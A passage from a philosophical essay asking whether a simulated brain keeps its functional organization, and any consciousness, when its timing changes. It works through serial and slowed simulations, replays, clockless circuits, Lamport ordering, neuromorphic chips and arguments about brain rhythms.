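Serial simulation also makes equal durations unequal. Suppose a worker simulates 100 neurons one at a time, in steps that each stand for 1 ms of brain activity. A silent neuron takes him a minute. A neuron that fires takes ten, because he also has to record its spike for all the neurons it connects to. A step takes 2 hours 25 minutes if five neurons fire and 9 hours 10 minutes if fifty do.

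At ten seconds per neuron, the worker would need more than 30,000 years to simulate one millisecond of a whole brain, with its 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. To control a real body at normal speed, he would have to finish each neuron in 10<sup>−14</sup> seconds. Light travels only three thousandths of a millimetre in that time, so he could hardly read records spread over any ordinary amount of paper. Unless a much coarser simulation would do, the body and its surroundings have to slow down with him.

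If each worker keeps the same pace, every halving of the workforce roughly doubles the length of a step, and it takes about 37 halvings to get from 10<sup>11</sup> workers to one. The series therefore changes both how the system works and how fast it runs. It also can't include living neurons, because they would need their signals on time. Chalmers's extension works only if the slowdown doesn't itself diminish consciousness.

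### Does the causal topology survive?

On Chalmers's definition, the serial simulation has the same functional organization. Each component has its own mark in its own place. If someone changed the mark for neuron A between two steps, the worker would write a different value for neuron C whenever C's rule required it. This also holds for states that never come up. All the influence now passes through one worker, but Chalmers allows the links between parts to be replaced if the pattern of dependence stays the same.

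Integrated information theory, by contrast, ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure. According to Campero and colleagues, it assigns little consciousness to a simulation on a serial processor, because the processor's own parts carry all the causal influence. A defender of the theory would presumably say the same about the worker. This objection concerns the route the influence takes, so it would apply equally if he worked as fast as a brain.

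On the relative-duration reading, the worker with 100 neurons does not preserve the organization, because some steps take almost four times as long as others. But he could easily make all the steps equally long by starting a new sheet every ten hours and resting whenever he finished early. (Ten hours is enough unless more than 55 neurons fire, so he might occasionally need a longer schedule.) The marks and the reasons for them would be the same. It is hard to see why his rest breaks should affect what the system feels, which is awkward for the relative-duration reading.

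He might also keep two notebooks, one for Dave and one for someone else, and alternate between them. No mark in either notebook depends on the other notebook, so on the order-only reading he preserves two organizations. Shiller finds the question less clear for interwoven computations in general. He describes one coherent view on which many minds can share a cluster of processors, and another on which the cluster can have at most one mind.

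### The nation of China

In Block's best-known example, China's officials agree to have a billion citizens realize someone's mind for an hour. Every citizen gets a two-way radio linked to other citizens and to an artificial body. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state of the whole system. Each citizen knows a single rule, such as what to do if the letter is G and a certain input arrives.

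Block's system is already serial, because only one of its billion people needs to act at each step. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* describes a version in which each citizen plays one neuron and telephones the others, so many can act at once. This version fits Chalmers's definition better, because each neuron has its own state, whereas in Block's version one letter represents the entire brain.

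Block considers the objection that his system would be too slow to detect ordinary events before they passed, or to talk or play bridge with us. In the telephone version, if each ten-second call simulated one millisecond, an hour of calls would produce about a third of a second of mental life.

Block replies that it is "hard to see why the system's time scale should matter". He suggests that we might meet intelligent creatures who seem almost inanimate until we watch time-lapse films of them and see them talking to one another. They can understand us only by watching slowed-down films of us. He thinks it would be crudely behaviouristic to deny them minds because of their pace.

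These creatures seem to be evenly slow, so they count against the absolute-duration reading but not the relative-duration reading. We can change the example so that everything on their planet also stops for a few weeks at irregular intervals. If an editor cut the motionless frames, the film would show the same conversations. The creatures would not notice the stops unless they looked at something that kept moving, such as us.

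Block's argument against functionalism requires his system to share our organization. A functionalist could respond by requiring a certain speed. Campero and colleagues mention a reading on which the example shows only that there are limits on the spacing and timing of computations. Block's second reply is that even if speed matters, a version of his system that works at normal speed is metaphysically possible, which is all his argument requires. Anyone who finds it absurd that a population could have a headache will probably find it just as absurd if everyone works very quickly.

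*Four Challenges to Functionalism* accepts that the process "could never take place fast enough" but considers the example intelligible anyway. It attributes our doubts to the system's size, which keeps us from picturing it as one cohesive thing. A highly intelligent being the size of a microbe might have the same trouble with a brain, since it would see only widely separated objects exchanging simple signals. Slowness might mislead us in the same way, since someone who watched the telephone version for an afternoon would see only a few rounds of calls and nothing that looked like thought.

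### Pen and paper

Vasco's *Pen & Paper Argument* uses the case of the single worker as an objection to the view that computation is enough for consciousness. On that view, someone who wrote out by hand the calculations behind one second of your present experience would produce an experience that felt no longer than a second, even though the work might take a thousand years. Vasco finds it incredible that simple logical operations on paper could be conscious.

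(A thousand years is optimistic for a neuron-by-neuron simulation. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and steps of 1 ms, it allows the writer less than a third of a millisecond per neuron.)

The page lists two replies. The first accepts the conclusion and denies that its strangeness is evidence against it, since modern physics is strange too. This reply requires equal tolerance of rival theories, including panpsychism, according to which consciousness is almost everywhere. The second adds a condition, such as a minimum intensity of computation within a region of space and time. According to the page, such a condition might lead to testable predictions, but it would be hard to justify and would abandon some of the usual reasons for functionalism. The condition would differ from the absolute-duration reading because it would exclude slow systems without requiring any exact duration.

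In the comments, a reader argues that slowing down a brain would also make its experiences take longer, and that nobody would conclude they were unreal. Vasco answers that the brain would have to slow down by its own local clock, and suggests that the nearest real example is a cryopreserved brain, which he doesn't think is conscious. But the neurons in a cryopreserved brain don't go through their usual states at any speed, so it is an example of Shiller's pause rather than of slowing. We would expect it to feel nothing while frozen if experience stops and resumes, and this has little bearing on a notebook in which someone is still writing.

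### Simulations and replays

Suppose the writer finishes the thousand-year notebook and someone photocopies it one page at a time. The copied pages appear in the right order, and the photocopier could produce them at any pace, even one page per simulated millisecond. But the copy is a replay of the writer's simulation, because each copied page depends on the matching original page and not on the copied page before it. If we changed a mark on copied page 100, copied page 101 would come out the same.

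The same distinction applies to living brains. In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, scientists keep a young man's brain in a nutrient bath, connected to a machine that can induce any pattern of neural firings and so give him any experience. If the machine stimulates only the nerves from the eyes and ears, the other neurons still make one another fire. If it instead makes every neuron fire according to a script, the neurons could fire at exactly the same times without affecting one another at all.

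Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a replay of this kind in a visual system with five identical neurons and two input nodes. Each neuron received signals from three of the others. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated one node and made only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded the voltage of every neuron during green light and then played the recordings back into the same neurons.

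A replay can simply overwrite each neuron's voltage. The simulation instead used a voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only if they differ. Gidon and colleagues tried it with three kinds of input:

- With no light, the clamp supplied the missing input, and all five neurons fired as they had under green light.
- With red light, all five fired again. The clamp supplied the input that one neuron lacked but injected nothing into the neuron that the red light had already activated.
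- With green light, the neurons did everything the recording required by themselves, so the clamp injected no current.

In the last case, every neuron made the others fire just as it would have with the clamp off, yet the system could no longer respond differently to red light. Gidon and colleagues conclude that the clamp changed the computation without affecting the activity. They argue that if consciousness depends on computation, a device that does nothing can alter or abolish it. They find this paradoxical and take it as a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness.

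The paper's example is five simulated neurons that supposedly see green, but it lets readers substitute any computation they think is conscious. However, its conclusion is stronger than Chalmers's principle requires. The principle implies that systems with the same organization have the same experiences, but it also allows systems with different organizations to have the same experiences. Chalmers can therefore agree that the clamp changes the organization without concluding that it changes the experience.

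Some philosophers think it would not. Campero and colleagues cite Colin Klein's remark that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This suggests that experience depends on what a brain actually does. Someone with this view could attribute experience to the brain with the idle clamp but deny it to the photocopied notebook, because no page in the notebook affects the next.

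The replays reproduce every spike at the recorded millisecond but remove some or all of the dependence, whereas the thousand-year pause keeps the dependence and changes the durations. All three readings require the same dependencies, whatever they add about time, so all three treat a replay as a different organization.

### States out of order

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham runs a "Copy", a simulation of himself. The simulation jumps ten seconds ahead, and the computer then works out the states in between in reverse order. The Copy still experiences time running forwards.

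*Dust*, a critique of the novel, objects that the computer could not produce the final state, including memories of the ten seconds, without first computing the states that led to those memories. Egan largely agrees, writing in *The Dust Theory FAQ* almost thirteen years after the novel that leaping ahead like this would almost certainly be impossible.

The computer could calculate the ten seconds in the normal order, store the results and display them backwards. The display would then be only a rearranged replay, and the original calculation would be enough to explain any experiences the Copy had.

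Once the computer had the final state, it could instead calculate each earlier state from the one after it. This requires rules that work in both directions, and a brain's rules probably don't. Neuron C, for instance, stays silent both when its two input spikes arrive far apart and when neither arrives, so its silence isn't enough to work out which happened. Even if the rules were reversible, the later states would cause the earlier ones. The order-only reading ignores how long a cause takes to have its effect, but not which state causes which.

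The table shows whether each case preserves the original organization. Where the answer is "No", the principle implies nothing about the system's experiences, so the system could still have some.

| Case | Order-only | Relative-duration | Absolute-duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand-year pause in a run at normal speed | Yes | No | No |
| One tick per millennium | Yes | Yes, if only the states at ticks count | No |
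| One worker, with steps of varying length | Yes | No | No |
| One worker, with steps of equal length | Yes | Yes, if only finished sheets count | No |
| One worker who finishes a sheet every millisecond | Yes | Yes, if only finished sheets count | Yes, if only finished sheets count |
| One citizen per neuron, with everything slowed equally | Yes | Yes | No |
| States calculated backwards | No | No | No |
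| A replay that overwrites every neuron | No | No | No |
| A clamp that is ready to intervene but never does | No | No | No |

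## Clocked and clockless implementations

The clerk who did the work of two needed a second sheet of paper to keep one component's new value from affecting the other's too early. Clocked computers solve this problem with registers, small memory cells that store new values only when a shared clock ticks. Clockless machines use extra messages instead. Neither the clock nor the messages have an obvious counterpart in a brain, so we have to ask whether a machine that uses them can still have the brain's functional organization.

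### How a clocked circuit settles

Suppose two components, X and Y, each copy the other at every step. If they start as [0, 1] and update simultaneously, they swap to [1, 0], then swap back, and so on. If X updates alone first, the pair becomes [1, 1] and stays there, and if Y updates alone first, the pair stays at [0, 0]. Noual and Sené (2017) classify networks by this kind of sensitivity to simultaneous updating.

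On a clocked chip, one register holds X and another holds Y, and a wire leads from each register to the input of the other. At each tick, both registers store whatever value has reached their inputs. Suppose that after a tick the new value takes 0.2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to reach X's input and 0.6 to reach Y's. If the ticks are 1 nanosecond apart, both inputs have settled by the next tick and the swap succeeds. It would also succeed if Y's input settled first, or flickered between 0 and 1 before settling. If the ticks were 0.5 nanoseconds apart, Y would store an old value and the swap would fail.

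The slowest path therefore limits how fast the clock can run. Below that limit, the order in which signals settle within a tick has no effect on any later state. Matherat and Jaekel point out in *Concurrent computing machines and physical space-time* that the logical time of such a computation is only an integer, which we convert into physical time by multiplying it by the average length of a tick. Such a computation is very close to the combinatorial-state automaton, where the whole list of states changes at once and nothing happens between changes.

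The clock signal has to reach every register at almost the same moment, which is difficult on a large chip. Matherat and Jaekel note that distributing the signal takes up much of a chip's area and produces much of its heat. This is one reason engineers build circuits without clocks.

### Requests and acknowledgements

In a clockless circuit, neighbouring parts coordinate by a "handshake". Martin and Nyström, in *Asynchronous Techniques for System-on-Chip Design*, describe a common version with four phases:

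1. The sender puts a value on the data wires and raises a request signal.
2. The receiver stores the value and raises an acknowledgement signal.
3. The sender lowers its request.
4. The receiver lowers its acknowledgement, and the sender may now send another value.

Each phase waits for the one before, so any of them could take a picosecond or a week. The only timing constraint is that the value must reach the receiver before the request does. Engineers often ensure this by making the request wire slower than the data wires. Alternatively, they use two wires for each bit, one that signals 0 and one that signals 1. While both are low, no value has arrived, so the circuit doesn't need a separate request or any assumption about which wire is faster.

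Many clockless circuits also contain a part called a C-element, which has two inputs and one output. The output becomes 1 once both inputs are 1, and returns to 0 once both are 0. If the inputs differ, the output keeps its previous value. The output therefore changes only after both inputs have changed, in either order.

### Circuits that work whatever the delays

A circuit is delay-insensitive if it works correctly whatever the delays in its parts and wires, as long as they are finite and greater than zero. The C-element tolerates any finite delay between its two input signals, producing the same output whether they arrive together or a year apart.

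The coincidence-detecting neuron C also has two inputs, but it is not delay-insensitive, because it does not fire if the two spikes arrive more than 1 ms apart. A delay-insensitive circuit can't reproduce this behavior with bare spikes, because any wire may be arbitrarily slow, and a signal that has not arrived by some deadline may still be on its way.

We can get round this by replacing silence with a message. Suppose A and B each send C either "spike" or "no spike" for every 0.5 ms of simulated time. A clockless version of C can then wait for both messages about each step and follow the rules of the earlier countdown. It gives the right answer however slow the wires are, but the circuit now has to carry messages even when there are no spikes.

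Very few circuits are delay-insensitive down to their individual gates. Martin and Nyström explain that in such a circuit every signal change must be acknowledged, meaning that it must cause another change. When a wire forks to two gates, often only one of them responds, and nothing shows that the signal has reached the other. Martin argued in 1990 that this rules out most useful circuits. In *The Eventual C-Element Theorem for Delay-Insensitive Asynchronous Circuits*, Manohar and Moses (2017) found circuits that his proof did not cover and set out to repair the result.

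Designers therefore usually make one timing assumption, that a signal reaches both ends of certain forks at effectively the same time. Martin and Nyström report that circuits with such forks can compute anything a Turing machine can. Keller, Katelman and Martin, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Timing Assumption for Speed-Independent Circuits*, prove that a weaker assumption is enough. If other wire delays can be ignored, the signal on one branch of a fork only has to arrive before a signal that has gone through a series of gates from the other branch. The order-only reading can include this requirement, because it concerns only which signal arrives first and still holds if every delay becomes a thousand times longer.

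### "Happened before"

Without a shared clock, we need a way to say which events come before which. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation for computers that communicate by messages. One event "happened before" another if

- both occur in the same process and the first comes earlier there, or
- the first is the sending of a message and the second is the receipt of that message, or
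- a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

Two events are "concurrent" if neither happened before the other. Lamport describes "happened before" as a relation of possible causal influence, so concurrent events could not have affected each other.

Suppose there are three processes, P, Q and R, with the following events.

| Process | Events, in order | Counter readings |
|---|---|---|
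| P | *p*<sub>1</sub> (sends a message to Q), *p*<sub>2</sub> | 1, 2 |
| Q | *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> (receives P's message), *q*<sub>3</sub> (sends a message to R) | 1, 2, 3 |
| R | *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> (receives Q's message) | 1, 4 |

Although P never sends anything to R, *p*<sub>1</sub> happened before *r*<sub>2</sub>, because a chain leads through *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>. But *p*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are concurrent, even if *p*<sub>2</sub> came an hour earlier by the clock. Concurrency also differs from simultaneity, because *r*<sub>1</sub> is concurrent with both *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> even though *p*<sub>1</sub> happened before *p*<sub>2</sub>.

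The last column shows readings from what Lamport calls logical clocks. Each process increases a counter between events and sends the reading with every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the reading it received, so R's counter jumps from 1 to 4. If one event happened before another, it has the lower number. The converse fails, since *p*<sub>2</sub> has a lower number than *r*<sub>2</sub> but did not happen before it. Other ways of advancing the counters would put concurrent events in a different order, and nothing in the system makes any one of these orders correct.

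The order-only reading can therefore take two forms. In the form defined earlier, events are moved in time by a single increasing function, which preserves the order of every pair. A looser form preserves only Lamport's relation, so *p*<sub>2</sub> may move from before *r*<sub>2</sub> to after it. The looser form suits the order-only reading better, because defenders of that reading include timing only where it affects a later state, and exchanging two concurrent events affects no later state.

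Lamport's relation covers only messages that processes actually send, so it is not itself a functional organization. To specify one, we would also need the relation for every possible run and the rules that determine each event.

Lamport compares his definition to special relativity, where observers can disagree about the order of two events if no signal could have passed between them. Matherat and Jaekel develop the comparison in *Relativistic Causality and Clockless Circuits* (2011). A delay-insensitive circuit depends only on the order of causally linked events, which all observers agree on, and not on the delays between them. The analogy is helpful, but relativity gives us little reason to apply this looser order to brains. Light crosses 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond, so observers could disagree about the order of two events in a brain only if the events were less than half a nanosecond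 apart.

### Making a clockless network act as if it had a clock

Awerbuch's *Complexity of Network Synchronization* (1985) showed how to run a program written for a clocked network on one whose messages take unpredictable times to arrive. As with neuron C, the difficulty is that a processor that has received nothing from a neighbour can't distinguish a late message from one the neighbour never sent. Because the delays have no limit, waiting longer does not help.

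Awerbuch's solution, a "synchronizer", adds messages. Every processor acknowledges each message it receives. A processor is "safe" once it has received acknowledgements for everything it sent in the current step. In the simplest synchronizer, each processor then reports to its neighbours that it is safe, and starts the next step when all of them have reported the same. By then, every message sent to it in the current step has arrived.

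This is fast but requires a report in each direction over every link at every step. Suppose we used it for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons that each send spikes to a thousand others, with steps of 1 ms and an average of one spike per neuron per second. About 10<sup>11</sup> spikes would arrive in each step, along with 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> safety reports, or roughly 2,000 for every spike.

Awerbuch's second method sends the reports up a tree to a leader, which then signals the whole network to proceed. This needs far fewer messages but takes longer, because the messages must travel up and down the tree. A third method divides the network into clusters, uses trees inside them, and lets neighbouring clusters report to each other. All three involve every processor in every step. Awerbuch and Peleg, in *Network synchronization with polylogarithmic overhead*, later found a synchronizer whose overhead grows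 much more slowly with the size of the network.

*Asynchronous Automata Networks Can Emulate Any Synchronous Automata Network* (Nehaniv 2003) proves a similar result for networks much closer to Chalmers's automata. Each part has a state and a rule that depends on its neighbours' states. In the clockless version, the parts can update in any order, one at a time or several together, as long as every part keeps getting turns.

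To make this work, each part stores its current state, its previous state and a counter that cycles through 0, 1 and 2. When a part's turn comes, it does nothing if any neighbour's counter is one behind its own. Otherwise it advances its counter, and if the counter goes from 0 to 1, it also updates its state by the original rule. The update uses the current state of any neighbour whose counter is 0 and the previous state of any neighbour whose counter is 1, since that neighbour has already updated.

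The pair X and Y, which got stuck when we updated them separately, now swap correctly.

| Turn | X: state, previous state, counter | Y: state, previous state, counter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| X | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| X again | 1, 0, 1 (waits for Y) | 1, 1, 0 |
| Y | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

When Y's turn comes, X has already changed to 1, but Y uses X's previous state and correctly becomes 0.

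Nehaniv's network preserves the sequence of states each part goes through, and each new state depends on the same earlier states as before. It needs extra memory and extra links. A part that had *n* states now has 3*n*<sup>2</sup>, and where X influenced Y but not the reverse, Y now influences X too, because X has to check Y's counter. The parts also waste many turns waiting. Hayes, Janes and Moore proved in *Life Won't Wait!* that if the turns come in random order, the resulting slowdown has a limit that depends only on the largest number of neighbours any part has.

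*Universality Frontier for Asynchronous Cellular Automata* (Baburin, Cook and colleagues, 2025) reduces the memory needed for cellular automata, in which identical cells form a regular grid. Its method replaces 10 states with 40, compared with 300 in Nehaniv's. But it spreads each original cell over a block of several new cells, so the original and new cells no longer match one to one.

The same paper suggests that the backward links are hard to avoid. It considers rows of identical cells in which each cell is affected only by itself and its neighbour on one side. Some of these rows can carry out any computation with a clock, but without one, and with no restriction on the order of updates, none can do more than a single finite-state machine. Baburin and colleagues conclude that communication in both directions is crucial for clockless cellular automata. The proof doesn't cover networks in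 general, but it shows that one-way communication can't replace the clock in this case.

The reverse simulation, of a clockless circuit on a clocked computer, is easier. Martin and Nyström explain that a correctly designed clockless circuit is equivalent to repeatedly picking any gate that is ready to change and changing it. A clocked computer can do this one gate per tick. It has to select which ready gate changes next, which physical delays determine in the clockless circuit, but it can select any of them if the circuit's results do not depend on the order.

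### A common cause and backward links

A clock affects every part of a machine, and an acknowledgement lets the receiver of a signal affect the sender. In a living brain, no central clock times the neurons, and a spike normally travels along an axon in one direction. If causal topology includes every causal link, a brain that uses a clock and one that uses acknowledgements both differ in topology from a living brain.

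The clock is the easier of the two to set aside. Every tick is the same, so a tick affects when a register changes but not which value it stores. In this respect the clock resembles a chip's power supply or a brain's oxygen supply. The parts stop if it fails, but we don't list it as a component because their states don't depend on differences in its state. The clock also makes the parts change together, which Chalmers's formal model assumes. A brain has no common step at which we can read off all its parts' states, so if anything the brain fits the model less neatly than a clocked chip does.

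An acknowledgement carries more information than a tick, since it shows that a particular receiver has stored a particular value. Like a tick, though, it affects only the timing of the sender's changes. In Nehaniv's network, Y's counter can make X wait, but it cannot alter the state that X eventually enters unless Y affected X in the original network. If we describe the network only by the states of the original parts, the rules no longer include the backward links.

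Whether either machine shares a brain's organization therefore depends on the grain of the description. If each neuron is a component, and the whole exchange of requests and acknowledgements counts as one link, both machines can have the same organization as the brain. If each wire and counter is a component, neither can. This is no special defect of clocks and handshakes, because at that level a silicon chip would differ from a neuron anyway. Chalmers also allows a system to have several organizations at once, so the extra wiring doesn't cancel the one that matches. (Integrated information theory, which rejects organizational invariance, gives the physical wiring more weight.)

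The principle of organizational invariance compares systems in corresponding states at a given time, but a clockless network may never be in a state that corresponds to one of the original's. In the table, for example, the current states after X's first turn are [1, 1], which the original pair never enters. Nehaniv deals with this by giving each part a "local time", the number of new states it has entered so far. Parts *d* links apart can differ in local time by at most (*d* + 2)/3, rounded down, so neighbours differ by at most one step and parts ten links apart by at most four.

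To find the original's tenth state, we have to collect each part's tenth state, even though the parts may have been in those states at different moments. Combining states from different moments is reasonable if the principle is about stretches of activity, as the thousand-year pause already suggested. It is harder to accept if an experience at an instant depends on the state of the whole system at that instant.

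The other difficulty is that damage spreads. If a neuron dies, the rest of the brain carries on without its spikes, but if a part of Nehaniv's network stops taking turns, its neighbours wait for it, their neighbours wait for them, and soon every part connected to it has stopped. Lamport notes that in one of his own methods, too, the failure of one process halts the whole system. He adds that failure makes sense only in terms of physical time, because without it one cannot tell a dead process from a slow one.

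A defender could say that death is not among the neuron's states, so the organization needn't specify what happens after a neuron dies. But people lose neurons without losing consciousness, and how a brain responds to such a loss seems to be one of its dispositions. If we add "dead" as a state, the replacement has to keep sending "no spike" for the dead part. A clocked machine can do this by treating a silent wire as a 0 at every tick. A handshaking machine needs a time limit after which it stops waiting for a signal, so whether it works correctly then depends on the delays.

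### When two signals arrive almost together

Some tasks require a circuit to choose between signals. Suppose two processors request access to the same memory, which only one can use at a time. An arbiter grants the first request that arrives and makes the other wait. If the requests arrive very close together, the arbiter can remain balanced between the two choices for a time. It eventually settles on one, but there is no upper limit on how long this may take, and electrical noise may determine which request wins.

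A clockless machine can simply wait until the arbiter has settled. A clocked machine meets the same problem when a signal from outside changes just as a register is storing it. It has to go on at the next tick, whether or not the register has settled. Engineers estimate the average time between failures as

*e*<sup>*t*/*τ*</sup> / (Δ × *f*<sub>s</sub> × *f*<sub>c</sub>),

where *t* is the time allowed for settling, *τ* measures how slowly the register leaves its balanced state, Δ is the length of the risky period around each tick, *f*<sub>s</sub> is how often the signal changes and *f*<sub>c</sub> is how often the clock ticks. For a signal that changes a million times a second and a clock that ticks a billion times a second, with *τ* at 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and Δ at 20, the results are as follows.

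| Time allowed for settling | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| None | 50 microseconds |
| 200 picoseconds | 6.7 hours |
| 400 picoseconds | 370,000 years |

The clocked machine always answers on time but is very occasionally wrong. The clockless machine avoids these errors by very occasionally answering late.

Delay-insensitive design can guarantee that exactly one of several competing requests wins arbitration, but not which one. Lamport avoids the physical race by granting requests in the order of their logical clock readings and breaking ties by a fixed ranking of the processes. A request made earlier in physical time may therefore lose to a concurrent one.

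Brains contain similar races. Suppose neurons F and G inhibit each other, and whichever receives input first fires and silences the other. F's input arrives 1 ms earlier than G's on average, but each arrival time varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1 ms. F's input then comes first about 76% of the time. If a replacement delays F's input by 1 ms, this probability falls to 50%. Both outcomes are still possible, but a functional isomorph also has to match their probabilities, which here depend on the delays.

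The order-only reading can accommodate this, since the probability of an order is still a fact about order. But a replacement must then keep the same odds in every race that matters, not just ensure that effects follow their causes. It could do so by reproducing the delays and their variation, by slowing all of them equally, or by choosing the winner at random with the right probabilities.

### Neuromorphic chips

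Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of spiking neurons in hardware, and their designers have handled time in very different ways.

IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, is clocked at the level of neurons and largely clockless below it. It has a million neurons in 4,096 cores. A shared tick, normally every 1 ms, starts each step, and clockless circuits carry spikes between cores during the step. Each spike takes effect at a set tick, between 1 and 15 ticks after it was sent, so the order in which spikes arrive within a tick doesn't matter.

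Intel's Loihi, from 2018, has about 130,000 neurons in 128 cores and no global clock. After the cores finish a step and deliver their spikes, they exchange "barrier" messages before starting the next step. This is a synchronizer in Awerbuch's sense. A step takes longer when more neurons fire, as it did for the worker who simulated neurons one at a time. Loihi 2, from 2021, has up to a million neurons and can complete a step in less than 200 nanoseconds. In 2024 Intel built Hala Point from 1,152 of these chips. It has 1.15 billion neurons, about 1% of the number in a human brain, and Intel says it can run them all 20 times faster than a brain.

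SpiNNaker, built at the University of Manchester, had a million ordinary processor cores by 2018. Each core normally updates its neurons every 1 ms using its own timer, and no synchronization barrier makes the cores wait for one another. The system treats a spike as occurring when it arrives, so physical time serves as simulated time. SpiNNaker2, developed with the Technical University of Dresden, has 152 cores on a chip.

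When a core falls behind on Loihi, the other cores wait for it, so the time step takes longer but every spike still has its proper effect. On SpiNNaker, the other cores carry on, so the durations stay right but some spikes arrive too late to have their proper effect. SpiNNaker's network may also drop spikes when it is congested. If functional organization consists of dependencies, Loihi's solution is better, even though SpiNNaker's timing looks more like a brain's.

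The neurons in BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, are analogue circuits whose voltages change continuously rather than in steps. They follow roughly the same equations as a biological neuron's voltage, but much faster. The first version ran about 10,000 times faster than biology. BrainScaleS-2, which has 512 neurons on each chip, runs about 1,000 times faster, so a process that takes 10 ms in a biological neuron takes 10 microseconds. Everything else has to speed up to match, because a delay of 1 microsecond in a digital link between two chips has the same effect as a delay of 1 ms in a brain.

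None of these chips shares the organization of a whole brain, because they have too few neurons and simplify the ones they have. We can still ask what their handling of time would preserve if each ran a circuit whose neurons it matched well enough. Even 1 ms steps would be too long for some circuits, such as the owl's.

| Chip | Order-only | Relative-duration | Absolute-duration |
|---|---|---|---|
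| TrueNorth with 1 ms ticks | Yes, if only states at ticks count | Yes, if only states at ticks count | Yes, if only states at ticks count |
| Loihi 2 at its own pace | Yes, if only finished steps count | No, because the steps vary in length | No |
| SpiNNaker with 1 ms updates | Yes, if no spike is late or lost | Yes, if no spike is late or lost | Yes, if no spike is late or lost |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Yes, if the links keep pace | Yes, if every delay is scaled equally | No |

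Loihi 2 raises the same difficulty for the relative-duration reading as the rest breaks of the worker who simulated neurons by hand. If an operator made the chip wait after each step until exactly 1 ms had passed since that step began, its cores would do the same work as before, but the chip would now satisfy all three readings.

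## Whether brain rhythms matter in themselves

A chip such as Loihi 2 treats two spikes as simultaneous if they belong to the same time step, even if its cores calculate them at different moments. When thousands of neurons in a brain fire together, they fire at nearly the same physical moment. Their combined electrical activity rises and falls in rhythms that electrodes on the scalp can detect. Some neuroscientists and philosophers suspect that these rhythms are part of what makes a brain conscious. If so, a machine could reproduce every dependence among a brain's neurons and still lack something necessary for experience.

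### Seth on order and living time

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably belongs only to living things and disputes the view that digital computation could be enough for it. He notes that only the order of steps matters in a Turing machine's computation, while a brain may rely on fine-grained timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. He raises this as a possibility and does not claim that it refutes the computational view.

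In his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth says more about time in living systems, which he describes as "physical, continuous and inescapable". A cell has to keep working to avoid decaying, so it can't wait indefinitely between one state and the next. He adds that experience itself flows and does not stutter from state to state.

Decay would prevent anyone from pausing a warm brain for a thousand years, but that doesn't explain why a mind that could survive such a pause would be any less conscious. How soon a cell must be repaired also depends on how fast it decays, so if repair and decay slowed by the same factor, as they would in Dyson's half-speed copy, the cell would survive just as well.

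Experience can seem to flow smoothly even when the input is not smooth, since twenty-four still pictures a second look like smooth movement. Perhaps something in the brain must still change smoothly. But a smooth process can run at any speed, so this would be a reason to require continuity, not any particular duration.

Seth argues that prediction connects life with experience. On his view, the brain constantly corrects its guesses about the world and the body, and this process is inseparable from staying alive. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but doubts that prediction is the right basis for it. A male funnel-web spider, for example, could avoid surprises by staying in his den, but he would never mate. Godfrey-Smith bases his own proposal on rhythms instead.

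### Rhythms and the unity of a moment

*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* points out that biological views of consciousness don't always make clear which property of animals computers lack, or why it matters. Godfrey-Smith gives a fairly definite answer. He conjectures that experience depends on a combination of two features of nervous systems, the network of synapses through which particular cells affect particular others, and large-scale activity such as brain waves. These waves come partly from ion movements too weak to trigger spikes.

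He also tries to explain why this combination should produce experience. At any moment, we attend to one thing while others stay in the background, and our mood, energy level and sense of our bodies affect the whole experience. We should expect this if brain activity takes the form of large patterns that many influences disturb at once, because what an animal sees, what it touches and how tired it is would all alter the same overall state.

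In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked conscious perception to neurons firing in synchrony in the gamma range, often at around 40 cycles per second. The philosopher Jesse Prinz developed a similar view in *The Conscious Brain* (2012). He holds that we consciously perceive something when attention makes it available to working memory, and that the brain does this through gamma synchrony. On his account, consciousness involves both the psychological role and the neural mechanism, so a system that filled the role without the rhythm would lack part of what consciousness involves.

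Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial mind must have physical patterns like those in brains, and that modelling them in software is not enough. He doesn't require the mind to be alive or made of the same materials as ours.

His explanation doesn't seem to need such a strong requirement, because it relies on many influences affecting one overall state. In a detailed simulation, the numbers that represent a brain wave also depend on sight, touch and tiredness at once. He could answer that numbers in separate memory cells don't form a single physical pattern. But a brain wave also consists of separate currents across the membranes of many cells. The electric fields of these currents do add together at every point in the tissue, whereas a computer has to perform the addition as a separate operation. We would still need a reason to think that this difference affects experience.

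Godfrey-Smith denies that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, yet differ in whether they are conscious. He therefore disagrees with functionalists partly about whether producing a physical rhythm is one of the things a system does or only a way of doing something else.

Ned Block raised a different objection with Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights constantly expose us to flicker at various frequencies, which might disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered greatly to consciousness, we might expect flicker to have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open. Bright stroboscopic light does make people see colours and patterns that aren't there, which partly answers Block. But people can describe these hallucinations, so the flicker must also have changed later activity in their brains.

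### Attention in flies

Much of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from fruit flies, whose brains have roughly 200,000 neurons and no cortex. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's visual field and recorded two electrical responses in its brain, one in the beta range (20–30 Hz) and one slower. According to Godfrey-Smith, different things affected the two responses.

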